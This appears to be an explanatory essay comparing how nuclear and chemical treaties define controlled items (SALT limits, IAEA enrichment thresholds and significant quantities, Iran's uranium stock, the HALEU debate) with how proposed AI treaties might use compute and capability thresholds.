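# How treaties define what they control: nuclear material, chemicals and AI models

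## What must a treaty's definition of a controlled item do?

Arms control treaties limit what states may build, own or trade. A controlled item is a material, object or technology that such a treaty, or a law, prohibits, limits or requires its holder to declare. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons and subjects their uranium and plutonium to inspection by the Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies similar controls to toxic chemicals. Since 2023 governments have also begun to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some researchers want a treaty that prohibits a class of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence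 Research Institute (MIRI) in California, is one draft of such a treaty. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

Drafters of nuclear and chemical treaties can define much of what they control by its physical composition, such as an isotope, its percentage in a material, or a molecule. An AI model is a file of numbers, and no instrument can measure how dangerous it is. Drafters therefore rely on substitutes, mainly the amount of computation used to develop the model and its test results. Whether those substitutes are good enough depends on what the definition has to achieve.

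### Why rivals need one definition

A court can eventually settle what a vague word in a domestic law means, but rival powers seldom accept such a court for their treaties. Each government interprets the treaty itself, monitors the other side with its own satellites and radars, and decides whether the other side is cheating. If the two governments interpret a word differently, one can comply in good faith and still appear to the other to be cheating.

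The 1972 *SALT I Interim Agreement*, a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, barred both countries from converting launchers for "light" intercontinental ballistic missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but did not define "heavy". On the day of signature, the US delegation put on record its regret that the Soviet side would not agree on a definition. It said it would count as heavy any missile with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed.

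The Soviet Union went on to deploy the SS-19, and the United States raised the issue of the missile's size in early 1975. But it had no rule on which to base a complaint, and the State Department conceded in a July 1979 review, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), that the missile's size was "not a violation".

The follow-up agreement, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), or SALT II, defined "heavy" by two weights. A missile is heavy if its launch-weight or its throw-weight exceeds that of the heaviest light missile either side had deployed when the treaty was signed. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is the weight of what it delivers: the vehicles that carry the warheads, the devices that release and aim them, and the aids that help them get past defences.

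The negotiators of 1972 did better with missile silos. They agreed that silo dimensions would not be "significantly increased", and the American ambassador proposed that this meant no more than 10 to 15 percent. His Soviet counterpart confirmed that reading. Even so, a limit on "dimensions" leaves room to argue about width and depth. SALT II moved to volume, capped the increase at 32 percent, and let each side split it between diameter and depth as it liked. (A silo 15 percent wider and no deeper has 1.15 × 1.15, or about 1.32, times the volume.)

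### Five tests for a definition

A treaty's definition of a controlled item must be one that states can agree on, and it must also pick out the features that make the item dangerous. Two states could agree on what a green missile is, but banning green missiles would protect nobody because a missile's color doesn't affect the harm it can do.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for rules on the most capable models, collects the general requirements for a legal definition, which should cover neither too much nor too little and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. For AI, it adds that a regulator should be able to tell whether a planned model falls under the rule before anyone builds it. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler want a regulatory measure that tracks risk and is easy to calculate, available early, externally verifiable and hard to evade.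 For treaties, these requirements can be reduced to five tests. The drink-driving limit, a maximum share of alcohol in the blood, shows how an ordinary rule fares on them.

1. Does the definition track the danger? Most rules use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the danger the rule is about. Blood alcohol is a proxy for bad driving, and an imperfect one: some people drive worse below the limit than others do above it.
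2. Can people measure it? Different people should get the same answer at a bearable cost. A blood test meets this standard far better than an officer's opinion that a driver seems unfit.
3. Can states apply it before the danger exists? A driver can count drinks before picking up the keys. For AI, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* treats this as the decisive test: developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when containing it may already be impossible.
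4. Can an outsider check it? A driver's own word settles nothing. Between rivals the outsider is the other government or an international inspectorate, and it usually has to check without learning the owner's secrets.
5. Does it keep its meaning over time? A given level of alcohol impairs a driver about as much now as it did forty years ago, so the number can stay where it is.

Heim and Koessler list resistance to evasion separately, but it mostly follows from the first and fourth tests. This is because an evader either finds something dangerous that the definition leaves out or hides something that it covers.

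The tests a definition must meet can conflict. Heim and Koessler accept that risk estimates and capability tests are closer to the danger than computation is, but they are also much harder to carry out, especially early. Stability and flexibility conflict too. SALT II defined "heavy" by reference to the missiles that existed on one date, so later missiles could not change the threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, instead defines frontier AI as models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best. This threshold moves by design, so an unchanged model can drop out of the definition once others overtake it. That suits an audit scheme for market leaders but would work badly for a prohibition, since a dangerous model stays dangerous after a better one appears. *Frontier AI Regulation* reviews several candidate definitions and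 finds none of them "fully satisfying".

### Four ways to define an item

A drafter can point to an item by its physical property, by a list, by purpose or by performance.

The blood alcohol limit and SALT II's launch-weight criterion are both definitions by physical property. Such definitions are easy to measure and stable. Their weakness is that the drafter has to establish separately how the property is linked to the danger.

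A treaty can define a controlled item by listing it. Anyone can apply a list, but it misses anything nobody had thought of when it was written. SALT II named the heavy bombers of its day: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. To cover future aircraft, it added any type that could carry out a heavy bomber's mission "in a manner similar or superior" to those. The two governments left a joint commission to settle the criteria for that judgement later.

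A treaty can define a controlled item by its purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites as a precedent an existing treaty ban on laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. That ban does not cover a laser built to measure distance, even if it could blind someone. A definition based on purpose stays close to what people fear and covers new inventions without an amendment. But inspectors can't measure purpose with an instrument, so they have to infer it from designs, quantities and paperwork.

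A treaty can define an item by its performance, just as a child-resistant bottle cap is defined as one that most young children on a test panel fail to open, whatever its shape or material. SALT II used this kind of definition for cruise missiles, based on what the other side could observe. Once a missile had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of that type counted as having that range.

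Performance is harder to judge when the same test has two possible explanations. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to test ordinary air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", that is, as part of a defence against long-range missiles. In 1973 and 1974, American observers concluded that the radar of a Soviet air-defence system, the SA-5, had probably tracked ballistic missiles in flight. This might have been the start of a forbidden upgrade, or equally a way of taking measurements on a test range, which, as the Soviet Union pointed out, the treaty did not limit. The State Department's review, printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, calls the activity "ambiguous". It stopped shortly after the United States complained.

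Treaties combine these methods, often to fix a definition that fails the fourth test. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft that served as tankers but were of a type listed as a heavy bomber. Under SALT II it promised to give them, within six months, "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that they could not do a bomber's job. American satellites could then tell a tanker from a bomber.

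### Isotopes and enrichment

Every uranium atom has 92 protons, but the number of neutrons varies. Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. The number in an isotope's name is its total of protons and neutrons, so uranium-235 has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 has 146. Uranium-235 is fissile, which means that neutrons of any speed can split its nucleus, while slow neutrons do not split uranium-238. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction.

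Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235 and 99.3 percent uranium-238, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Enrichment means both the share of uranium-235 in a quantity of uranium and the process of raising that share. An enrichment plant separates uranium into two streams, one with a higher share of uranium-235 and one with a lower share, without creating any more uranium-235.

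Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20 percent uranium-235 or more. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains more than the natural level but less than 20 percent. Competent laboratories that analyse the same sample should find the same enrichment, within instrument error. Nuclear law uses separate concepts, critical mass and significant quantity, for how much material a weapon needs.

States still need to agree on what a treaty's terms mean. The IAEA publishes its glossary to give them a shared vocabulary, but warns that it has no legal status and should not be used to settle disputes over what a safeguards agreement means. The 20 percent enrichment threshold has a firmer legal basis because it also appears in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, the template for agreements that widen the agency's access.

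### Models, computation and tests

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour nobody writes out line by line. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the network produces an output, such as a guess at the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The model gains its abilities as this process is repeated over an enormous amount of data. The finished weights are digital information, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that anyone who obtains them can copy them without the physical obstacles that surround fissile material.

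The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. Pre-training exposes the network to vast and varied data, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example with a smaller set of selected examples or with rewards for correct answers. Inference is the use of the trained model to compute a reply to a question. Many recent models generate intermediate steps before they answer, so the same weights can give better results with more computation. Developers also combine a model with other software, such as a chat window, a web browser or a filter, and the whole package is called a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. A treaty's drafters have to decide whether a rule covers the model or the system.

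The usual unit for the size of a training run is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP is a count, like the kilometres a car has driven. A chip's speed is a different quantity, FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip at full speed performs

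3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A thousand of these chips would reach 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in ten weeks. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model, and a compute threshold is a legal limit or trigger set in FLOP, such as the 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act.

Alternatively, a treaty can define a controlled model by what it can do. A capability evaluation is a systematic attempt to measure this. A benchmark is a standardised test with a fixed set of tasks, which lets testers compare models' scores. A capability threshold is a legal limit or trigger based on such results. Scores depend partly on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A clumsy instruction or a missing tool can hide an ability, so a high score is better evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*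 (2026) notes that testers cannot currently put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Scores can also overstate a model's abilities, for instance when its training data included the test questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the poor match between pre-release test results and real-world behaviour.

### The contrast between uranium and AI

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure enrichment to tell civilian reactor fuel from weapons material, but inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a prohibited one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the same argument using the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but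 permitted the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads, and physical measurement could distinguish them. The paper argues that AI has no comparable method that experts would all accept.

A laboratory can establish that a sample is 20 percent uranium-235, but not that 20 percent is the right threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an even less clear case of definition by physical properties, because its central prohibition depends on why someone holds a chemical. AI training uses physical chips and electricity, and an outsider could in principle verify how many operations a cluster of chips has performed. Training compute may therefore be easier to measure and check from outside than its lack of a physical trace suggests. It does worse on the fifth test, because improved methods let developers get more capability from the same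 amount of compute.

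## How does nuclear law turn physics into numbers?

Enrichment describes the composition of uranium, but nuclear law must also specify quantities, because nobody can make a weapon from a gram of highly enriched uranium. The physics behind those quantities starts with critical mass, the smallest mass of a fissile material, in a given form and setting, that sustains a chain reaction.

### Critical mass

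A uranium-235 nucleus usually releases two or three neutrons when it splits. Each neutron can split another nucleus, be absorbed without causing a split, or escape from the material. The reaction sustains itself if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission causes another fission. Physicists call this average the multiplication factor, *k*. If *k* is 0.9, then 1,000 fissions lead to 900, those lead to 810, and after 50 rounds only about five are left.

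Size matters because fissions happen throughout a lump of material, while neutrons escape only through its surface. A ball with twice the diameter has eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. At the critical mass, that share is just small enough for *k* to equal 1.

Other conditions change the losses too. A sphere has the least surface for its mass, as Atomic Archive's *Critical Mass* explains, so a thin sheet of the same metal would leak more neutrons. In denser material the nuclei are closer together, so a neutron is more likely to hit one on its way out. A surrounding layer that reflects neutrons back lowers the critical mass. Water can lower it too, because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones. The European Nuclear Society's *Critical mass* therefore defines critical mass as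 a smallest mass "under fixed conditions".

Uranium-235 therefore has many critical masses, one for each set of conditions, and an engineer can change those conditions by altering the shape or surroundings of the metal. Under given conditions, the critical mass is the same in every country and every decade. It depends on how likely a neutron of a given speed is to split a nucleus and on how many neutrons come out. Physicists have measured these properties more precisely since the 1940s, but the properties are identical in every uranium-235 atom and engineers cannot alter them.

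Critical mass rises as enrichment falls, because uranium-238 absorbs many neutrons without splitting. A lump with more uranium-238 loses more neutrons inside, so it has to be larger in order to lose a smaller share at the surface. Extra size can only compensate so far, because the loss at the surface cannot fall below zero. In an imaginary block of uranium so large that no neutron escapes, *k* depends only on the composition. If *k* is below 1 even there, no mass of that material can go critical. For uranium metal on its own, the calculated threshold is a little under 6 percent uranium-235.

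The reactor at Iran's Bushehr power plant runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). A solid block of uranium metal with the same enrichment could not sustain a chain reaction at any size, but the reactor can because the water around its fuel slows the neutrons.

### Significant quantities

The IAEA uses the significant quantity (SQ), the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It cannot simply write a critical mass into a rule, because critical mass depends on conditions that a weapon-maker would choose later and in secret. The SQ varies with the material, and especially with how much work is still needed to make it into a weapon.

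Direct-use material can go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment and without transmutation, the conversion of one isotope or element into another. It includes highly enriched uranium, as well as uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium, and plutonium, which they make from uranium-238. The IAEA excepts plutonium that contains 80 percent or more plutonium-238. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel also counts, although someone would first have to separate it from highly radioactive waste. All other nuclear material is indirect-use, including low-enriched uranium, natural uranium, thorium and depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium does.

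The IAEA's glossary gives these values:

| Material | Category | One SQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium | Direct use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium | Direct use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium | Indirect use | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | Indirect use | 10 tonnes of uranium |
| Depleted uranium | Indirect use | 20 tonnes of uranium |
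| Thorium | Indirect use | 20 tonnes of thorium |

The IAEA warns against reading the SQs in the table as critical masses. An SQ includes an allowance for the material that a manufacturer would unavoidably lose in converting and shaping it. It is also a fixed figure, whereas a critical mass depends on the material's shape and surroundings. Natural uranium metal has no critical mass on its own, but natural uranium has an SQ of 10 tonnes because a state could enrich it. Ten tonnes at 0.7 percent contain about 70 kg of uranium-235, which is close to the 75 kg that the IAEA sets for low-enriched uranium.

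An SQ is not the minimum amount needed for a weapon either. Moore (2025) corrects this common misreading in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* and notes that the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium.

For enriched uranium, the number of SQs in a stock is

mass of uranium × enrichment ÷ mass of uranium-235 in one SQ.

A stock of 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 5 percent contains 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 kg of uranium-235. Because the uranium is low-enriched, this counts as 50 ÷ 75 = 0.67 SQ. The same 50 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium would count as 50 ÷ 25 = 2 SQ. The low-enriched stock counts for less because its owner would still have to enrich it further, which takes time and leaves some of the uranium-235 behind in the depleted stream.

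This way of counting produces a jump at 20 percent enrichment. A stock of 125 kg of uranium at exactly 20 percent contains 25 kg of uranium-235, or one SQ. At 19.9 percent it contains 24.9 kg and counts as a third of an SQ. People chose the 20 percent line, and the metal itself does not change abruptly there. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement also uses the effective kilogram, a unit with no such jump. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The two stocks come to 5.00 and 4.95 effective kilograms.

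### From quantities to inspections

Inspectors have to visit often enough to notice a missing SQ before the state can use it. How often that is depends on the form of the material. The IAEA calls the time a state would need to turn a material into finished metal components for a nuclear explosive the conversion time, and its glossary gives these estimates:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
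| --- | --- |
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as pure compounds, in unirradiated mixtures or in scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent, and thorium | 3–12 months |

These figures assume that the state has already built all the plants it needs, tested the processes, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the device. The figures also leave out the time needed to move the material to the plant and assemble the device afterwards.

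The IAEA's inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component, based on the SQ, and a timeliness component, based on the conversion time. To meet the quantity component, inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more over a whole accounting period, and that nobody has secretly produced or separated direct-use material at the plant. Looking at the whole period covers slow removal. A plant that lost 500 grams of uranium-235 a week from its highly enriched stock would lose a full SQ in 50 weeks, though no single week's loss would stand out.

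The timeliness component covers the removal of an SQ all at once. A yearly stocktaking would reveal the theft of 25 kg of uranium-235 in metal form, but perhaps 11 months after the thief could have finished the components. Inspectors therefore also need to check during the year, and more often where the conversion time is short.

The size of the SQ determines much of the IAEA's workload. Moore estimates that if the IAEA lowered the figure for plutonium from 8 kg to 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. He calls the agency chronically underfunded and expects any such change to be politically charged.

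The IAEA developed its uniform inspection criteria between 1988 and 1995, assuming that any state might be able to convert diverted material. It has since moved towards a separate plan for each state, which takes account of the state's nuclear industry and record of cooperation. These plans still use the SQ as their unit. For instance, a target can be a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a set period.

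### How inspectors measure uranium

Enrichment plants process uranium as uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine. To find how much uranium-235 a cylinder of it contains, an inspector multiplies the weight of the contents by the share of that weight that is uranium, and then by the enrichment. For example, a cylinder with 100 kg of hexafluoride at 60 percent enrichment contains about 67 kg of uranium, and so about 40 kg of uranium-235, or 1.6 SQ.

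The weight comes from a scale. For material in a tank, inspectors can measure the volume and multiply it by the density.

The inspector can first check the enrichment by placing a radiation detector next to the closed cylinder. Each isotope that emits gamma rays has its own set of gamma-ray energies, so the measured spectrum can be used to identify the isotopes. Comparing it with a standard of known composition gives their amounts. This is a form of non-destructive assay, or measurement that leaves the item intact. A fairly simple detector with a sodium iodide crystal can be enough to measure uranium enrichment. Plutonium usually contains several isotopes, and telling them apart requires a detector with much finer resolution.

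More precise results require destructive analysis. The inspector takes a small sample, which goes to a laboratory such as the IAEA's own at Seibersdorf in Austria. Chemists there dissolve the sample, for instance in nitric acid, and measure its uranium content by titration. They add a reagent of known composition until the reaction is complete, then calculate the amount of uranium from the amount of reagent they added. Each measurement uses about 40 milligrams of uranium.

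The laboratory measures enrichment with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. In one version, a technician puts at most a few millionths of a gram of the sample on a metal filament and heats it to between 1,600 and 2,000 degrees Celsius in a vacuum. The heat turns the atoms into ions, which carry an electric charge, and the instrument forms them into a beam. Ions of different mass follow different paths, so uranium-235 and uranium-238 reach the detectors separately. The ratio of the two signals gives the ratio of the isotopes.

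Each of these results has an uncertainty. Random errors scatter the readings around the true value, and repeating the measurement reduces their effect. Systematic errors, such as those of a badly adjusted scale, push every reading the same way, so repetition doesn't reduce them. Laboratories therefore calibrate their instruments with certified reference materials. An authoritative body establishes each material's composition and issues a certificate stating the values and their uncertainties. International target values also exist for the quality of measurements at nuclear plants, and the IAEA can consider how well a country meets them when it plans inspections.

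Enrichment is a ratio, so it is the same in a milligram of uranium as in the whole of a well-mixed cylinder, and two laboratories can agree on it within their combined uncertainty. Both compare their samples with standards that trace back to accepted reference values, and neither has to know who owns the uranium or what it is for. The IAEA relies on this when it sends samples to a network of qualified laboratories in its member states. If two results differ by more than the uncertainty allows, somebody has made an error, taken an unrepresentative sample, or tampered with a sample. Further sampling can help determine which.

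Measuring the total stock of a large plant is harder than measuring a sample. If 5,000 kg of uranium-235 pass through a plant in highly enriched form each year, and the plant's accounts are uncertain by half a percent, the uncertainty is 25 kg, a full significant quantity (SQ). Some material also stays behind in pipes and filters, where operators often have to estimate it. The difference between the recorded stock and the stock found in a physical inventory is called material unaccounted for, and someone who removed material could try to pass it off as part of this difference. This is one reason inspectors also put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas.

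### Iran's enriched uranium

Iran shows what these numbers can establish and what they depend on. Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 June 2025, the United States joined in later that month, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, estimates that on the day the attacks began Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, in the form of hexafluoride. The figure counts only the uranium and leaves out the fluorine. At 60 percent, it contains

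440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or 264.5 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 SQ.

The words "up to" make this a ceiling. The same calculation works for the rest of Iran's hexafluoride:

| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | SQs, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 if at 20 percent, 0.5 if just below |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
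| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |

If every batch was at the top of its range, the uranium at 5 percent contained more uranium-235 than the uranium at 60 percent but counted as fewer than half as many SQs. Because of the jump at 20 percent, the count in the second row depends on which side of that line the material falls, and a description such as "up to 20 percent" does not specify which side.

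Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said that the 60 percent stock could allow Iran to build as many as 10 nuclear bombs, but cautioned that this does not mean Iran has such a weapon (PBS, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). His number is close to the SQ count of 10.6. But an SQ is a planning figure for inspectors, and a particular designer might be able to make fewer or more weapons from the stock.

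The estimate rests on good evidence. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) explains that the agency used Iran's declarations, its inspectors' work up to 12 June 2025, and projections based on how the enrichment plants had operated in the past. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The remaining 8 kg contain at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of an SQ, so even a large error there would hardly change the total.

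The IAEA lacks access to Iran's highly enriched uranium hexafluoride. This is a pure uranium compound, so its conversion time is one to three weeks. By early September 2025, after two and a half months without access, the IAEA described its verification of this material as overdue by its standard practice. The conversion time assumes working plants, so it does not mean that Iran could have made weapon components within weeks. The attacks damaged Iran's facility for turning uranium into metal, though the IAEA cannot inspect that facility either.

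Satellite pictures are a poor substitute for inspections on site. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 percent. The pictures could not show whether the vehicles were carrying any of the uranium away. The agency asked to visit, and Iran answered that the complex had come under illegal military attack.

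By the five tests for a definition, Iran's uranium is as measurable as ever, but no outsider can currently check it. Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on inspections could not proceed under the threat of further attacks, the Associated Press reported. At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the preceding quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Seventeen months after the first attacks, the IAEA still could not establish how much of the 440.9 kg remained or where it was.

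## How much of the nuclear definition is physics, and how much is choice?

Expressing Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium as 10.6 significant quantities (SQs) relies on three layers of numbers. The bottom layer consists of constants of nature, such as how readily a neutron of a given speed splits a uranium-235 nucleus. These constants determine the enrichment below which uranium metal cannot sustain a chain reaction, no matter how much of it there is.

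The middle layer consists of engineering assumptions about how skilled the weapon-makers are, how much metal they waste, and how big an explosion counts as success. The right assumptions differ from one weapon-maker to another and change as knowledge spreads, and governments keep much of the evidence secret.

The top layer consists of lines that officials drew, including the 20 percent threshold and the 25 kg in one SQ of highly enriched uranium (HEU). Physics and engineering limit where officials could sensibly draw them. Within those limits, the choice has depended on the cost of reactors, inspectors' budgets and what other governments would accept.

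### The origin of the 20 percent line

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share American nuclear technology for peaceful uses. The first exports were to be research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments and for making isotopes. More highly enriched fuel allows a smaller core and a denser flow of neutrons. A 1954 policy directive required exported fuel to be "of less than weapons grade", but no official had determined what that meant.

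*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces that limit to a memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, then director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. Hafstad began with the physics, writing that below about 5 percent enrichment, even an unlimited mass of uranium could not explode. Later calculations put the figure a little under 6 percent. He then turned to engineering. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had advised that uranium at 10 percent was unsuitable for any practical weapon, and Hafstad considered it "safe in any quantity". But Los Alamos could not name a definite level at which uranium became suitable.

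The rest of the choice depended on reactor performance. American research reactors ran on uranium enriched to 93 percent. With fuel enriched to 20 percent, they would need only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235, which Hafstad did not consider a large sacrifice in cost or usefulness. He thought that making a weapon from such fuel would take "the utmost ingenuity", but he did not rule it out, so he also limited how much uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent a country could hold. This limit fell from about 100 kg at 10 percent enrichment to about 31 kg at 20 percent.

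The cap was meant to keep every country from having enough material for a single weapon. To calculate it, Hafstad also had to decide how small a device's explosion could be for it to still count as a nuclear weapon. He chose the equivalent of one kiloton of TNT, less than a tenth of the power of the first atomic bombs.

The cap soon failed. Hafstad had expected most customers to want reactors of very low power, many of which could run on 10 percent fuel. Instead, American companies sold several larger ones that each held 20 to 30 kg of 20 percent uranium. After one refuelling, the new and spent fuel at a single such reactor could put a country over 31 kg. In 1958 the United States also dropped the 20 percent limit and began to export weapon-grade uranium. By 1978 it had shipped almost 18 tons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*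 (2025) adds that the United States and the Soviet Union used such reactors to win allies, and together supplied about forty countries without nuclear weapons.

After India's first nuclear test, in 1974, changed attitudes, the United States revived the 20 percent limit for new exports, but nobody revived the cap. Brown and Glaser point out that the IAEA's later definition does not quite match Hafstad's analysis. The IAEA treats all uranium below 20 percent as unusable in an explosive without further enrichment, whereas Hafstad thought uranium between 10 and 20 percent was safe only in limited amounts.

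A limit chosen as a compromise can still be technically sound. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, compared fuels from slightly enriched to weapon-grade. Fresh fuel is more useful to a weapon-maker if it is more enriched, but less enriched fuel contains more uranium-238, some of which the reactor turns into plutonium. Taking both into account, Glaser found that a limit just under 20 percent was useful and argued against designing new research reactors for fuel between 20 and 50 percent. His result supports the limit for the type of reactor that Hafstad had in mind.

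### A 10 percent line that nearly was

A group of technical advisers recommended the SQ values to the IAEA in 1977, and the IAEA still uses them. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) notes that the advisers carefully described the values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

In a State Department cable of October 1977, the United States put the lower boundary of high-enriched material at 10 percent. It was prepared to accept 20 percent, but understood that the IAEA had practical problems making distinctions at that value. For low-enriched uranium (LEU), it proposed 75 kg of uranium-235 and said 100 kg would also be acceptable.

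Shea and Smith (1978), in *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*, explained the cable to the heads of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where both were senior officials. They reported that its numbers were not based on a formal study and that nobody had rigorously checked whether they were consistent with each other. The commission's staff preferred 20 percent, mainly because American domestic rules already used it. The staff also thought that 75 to 100 kg for LEU was disproportionately small compared with 25 kg for HEU. They argued that a weapon-maker can use HEU directly but cannot use LEU directly in any quantity, so either the HEU figure was too high or the LEU figure was too low.

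Two parts of one government therefore preferred thresholds that differed by a factor of two, and the difference did not come from any new measurement of uranium.

The choice matters most for material close to the 20 percent line. Suppliers enrich much research reactor fuel to 19.75 percent to stay just below it, and 100 kg of uranium at that enrichment counts as 0.26 SQ. At 20 percent it would count as 0.80 SQ. LEU counts for less because enriching it further takes time and loses some uranium-235, but near 20 percent the losses are very small. Cochran calculates that 375 kg of uranium at about 20 percent, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235, would yield 79 to 80 kg at 93.5 percent. That product contains roughly 74 kg of uranium-235, so almost none is lost. Yet the same stock counts as one SQ before the extra enrichment and about three afterwards. Only the time and equipment needed for that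 last step can justify the difference.

### The dispute over HALEU

High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) is uranium enriched to at least 10 but less than 20 percent, though some definitions start at 5 percent. For decades it was used mainly in research reactors, in small amounts. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent. Many of the small or advanced power reactors that companies now want to build need HALEU, and most designers favour 19.75 percent enrichment. One of these reactors may hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms of HALEU, compared with the 31 kg that Hafstad would have allowed an entire country.

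Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, argue that such quantities make the 20 percent line unsafe. Using published data, they estimate that HALEU enriched above about 12 percent could serve in a practical weapon, and that a single reactor may contain enough for one. They would limit power reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 percent. If governments allow more, the group wants them to guard significant amounts of HALEU as strictly as HEU and plutonium, under rules designed to prevent theft. Current rules for HALEU aim only to detect theft early.

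The group also examined how the United States came to exempt HALEU from its strictest rules. The Atomic Energy Commission ordered a new study in the mid-1960s and later exempted any quantity of uranium enriched to below 20 percent from its domestic security rules. Its reasons are still secret. Kemp and colleagues suspect that the small stocks of HALEU at research reactors seemed harmless. They add that the commission's industry advisers expected most future reactors to run on plutonium, a much more attractive bomb material, so HALEU would have added little risk.

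Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, dispute both the engineering and the proposed limit. They object that the estimate applies a simple formula far outside the conditions for which physicists derived it. They also disagree with Kemp and colleagues about the 1984 congressional testimony of J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos and one of the group's main sources. Kemp and colleagues cite Mark as confirming that uranium is usable in weapons down to 10 percent enrichment. Cosgrove and Read quote more of the testimony, in which Mark said that one could imagine such a weapon "on paper" but that the penalties would be "quite tremendous".

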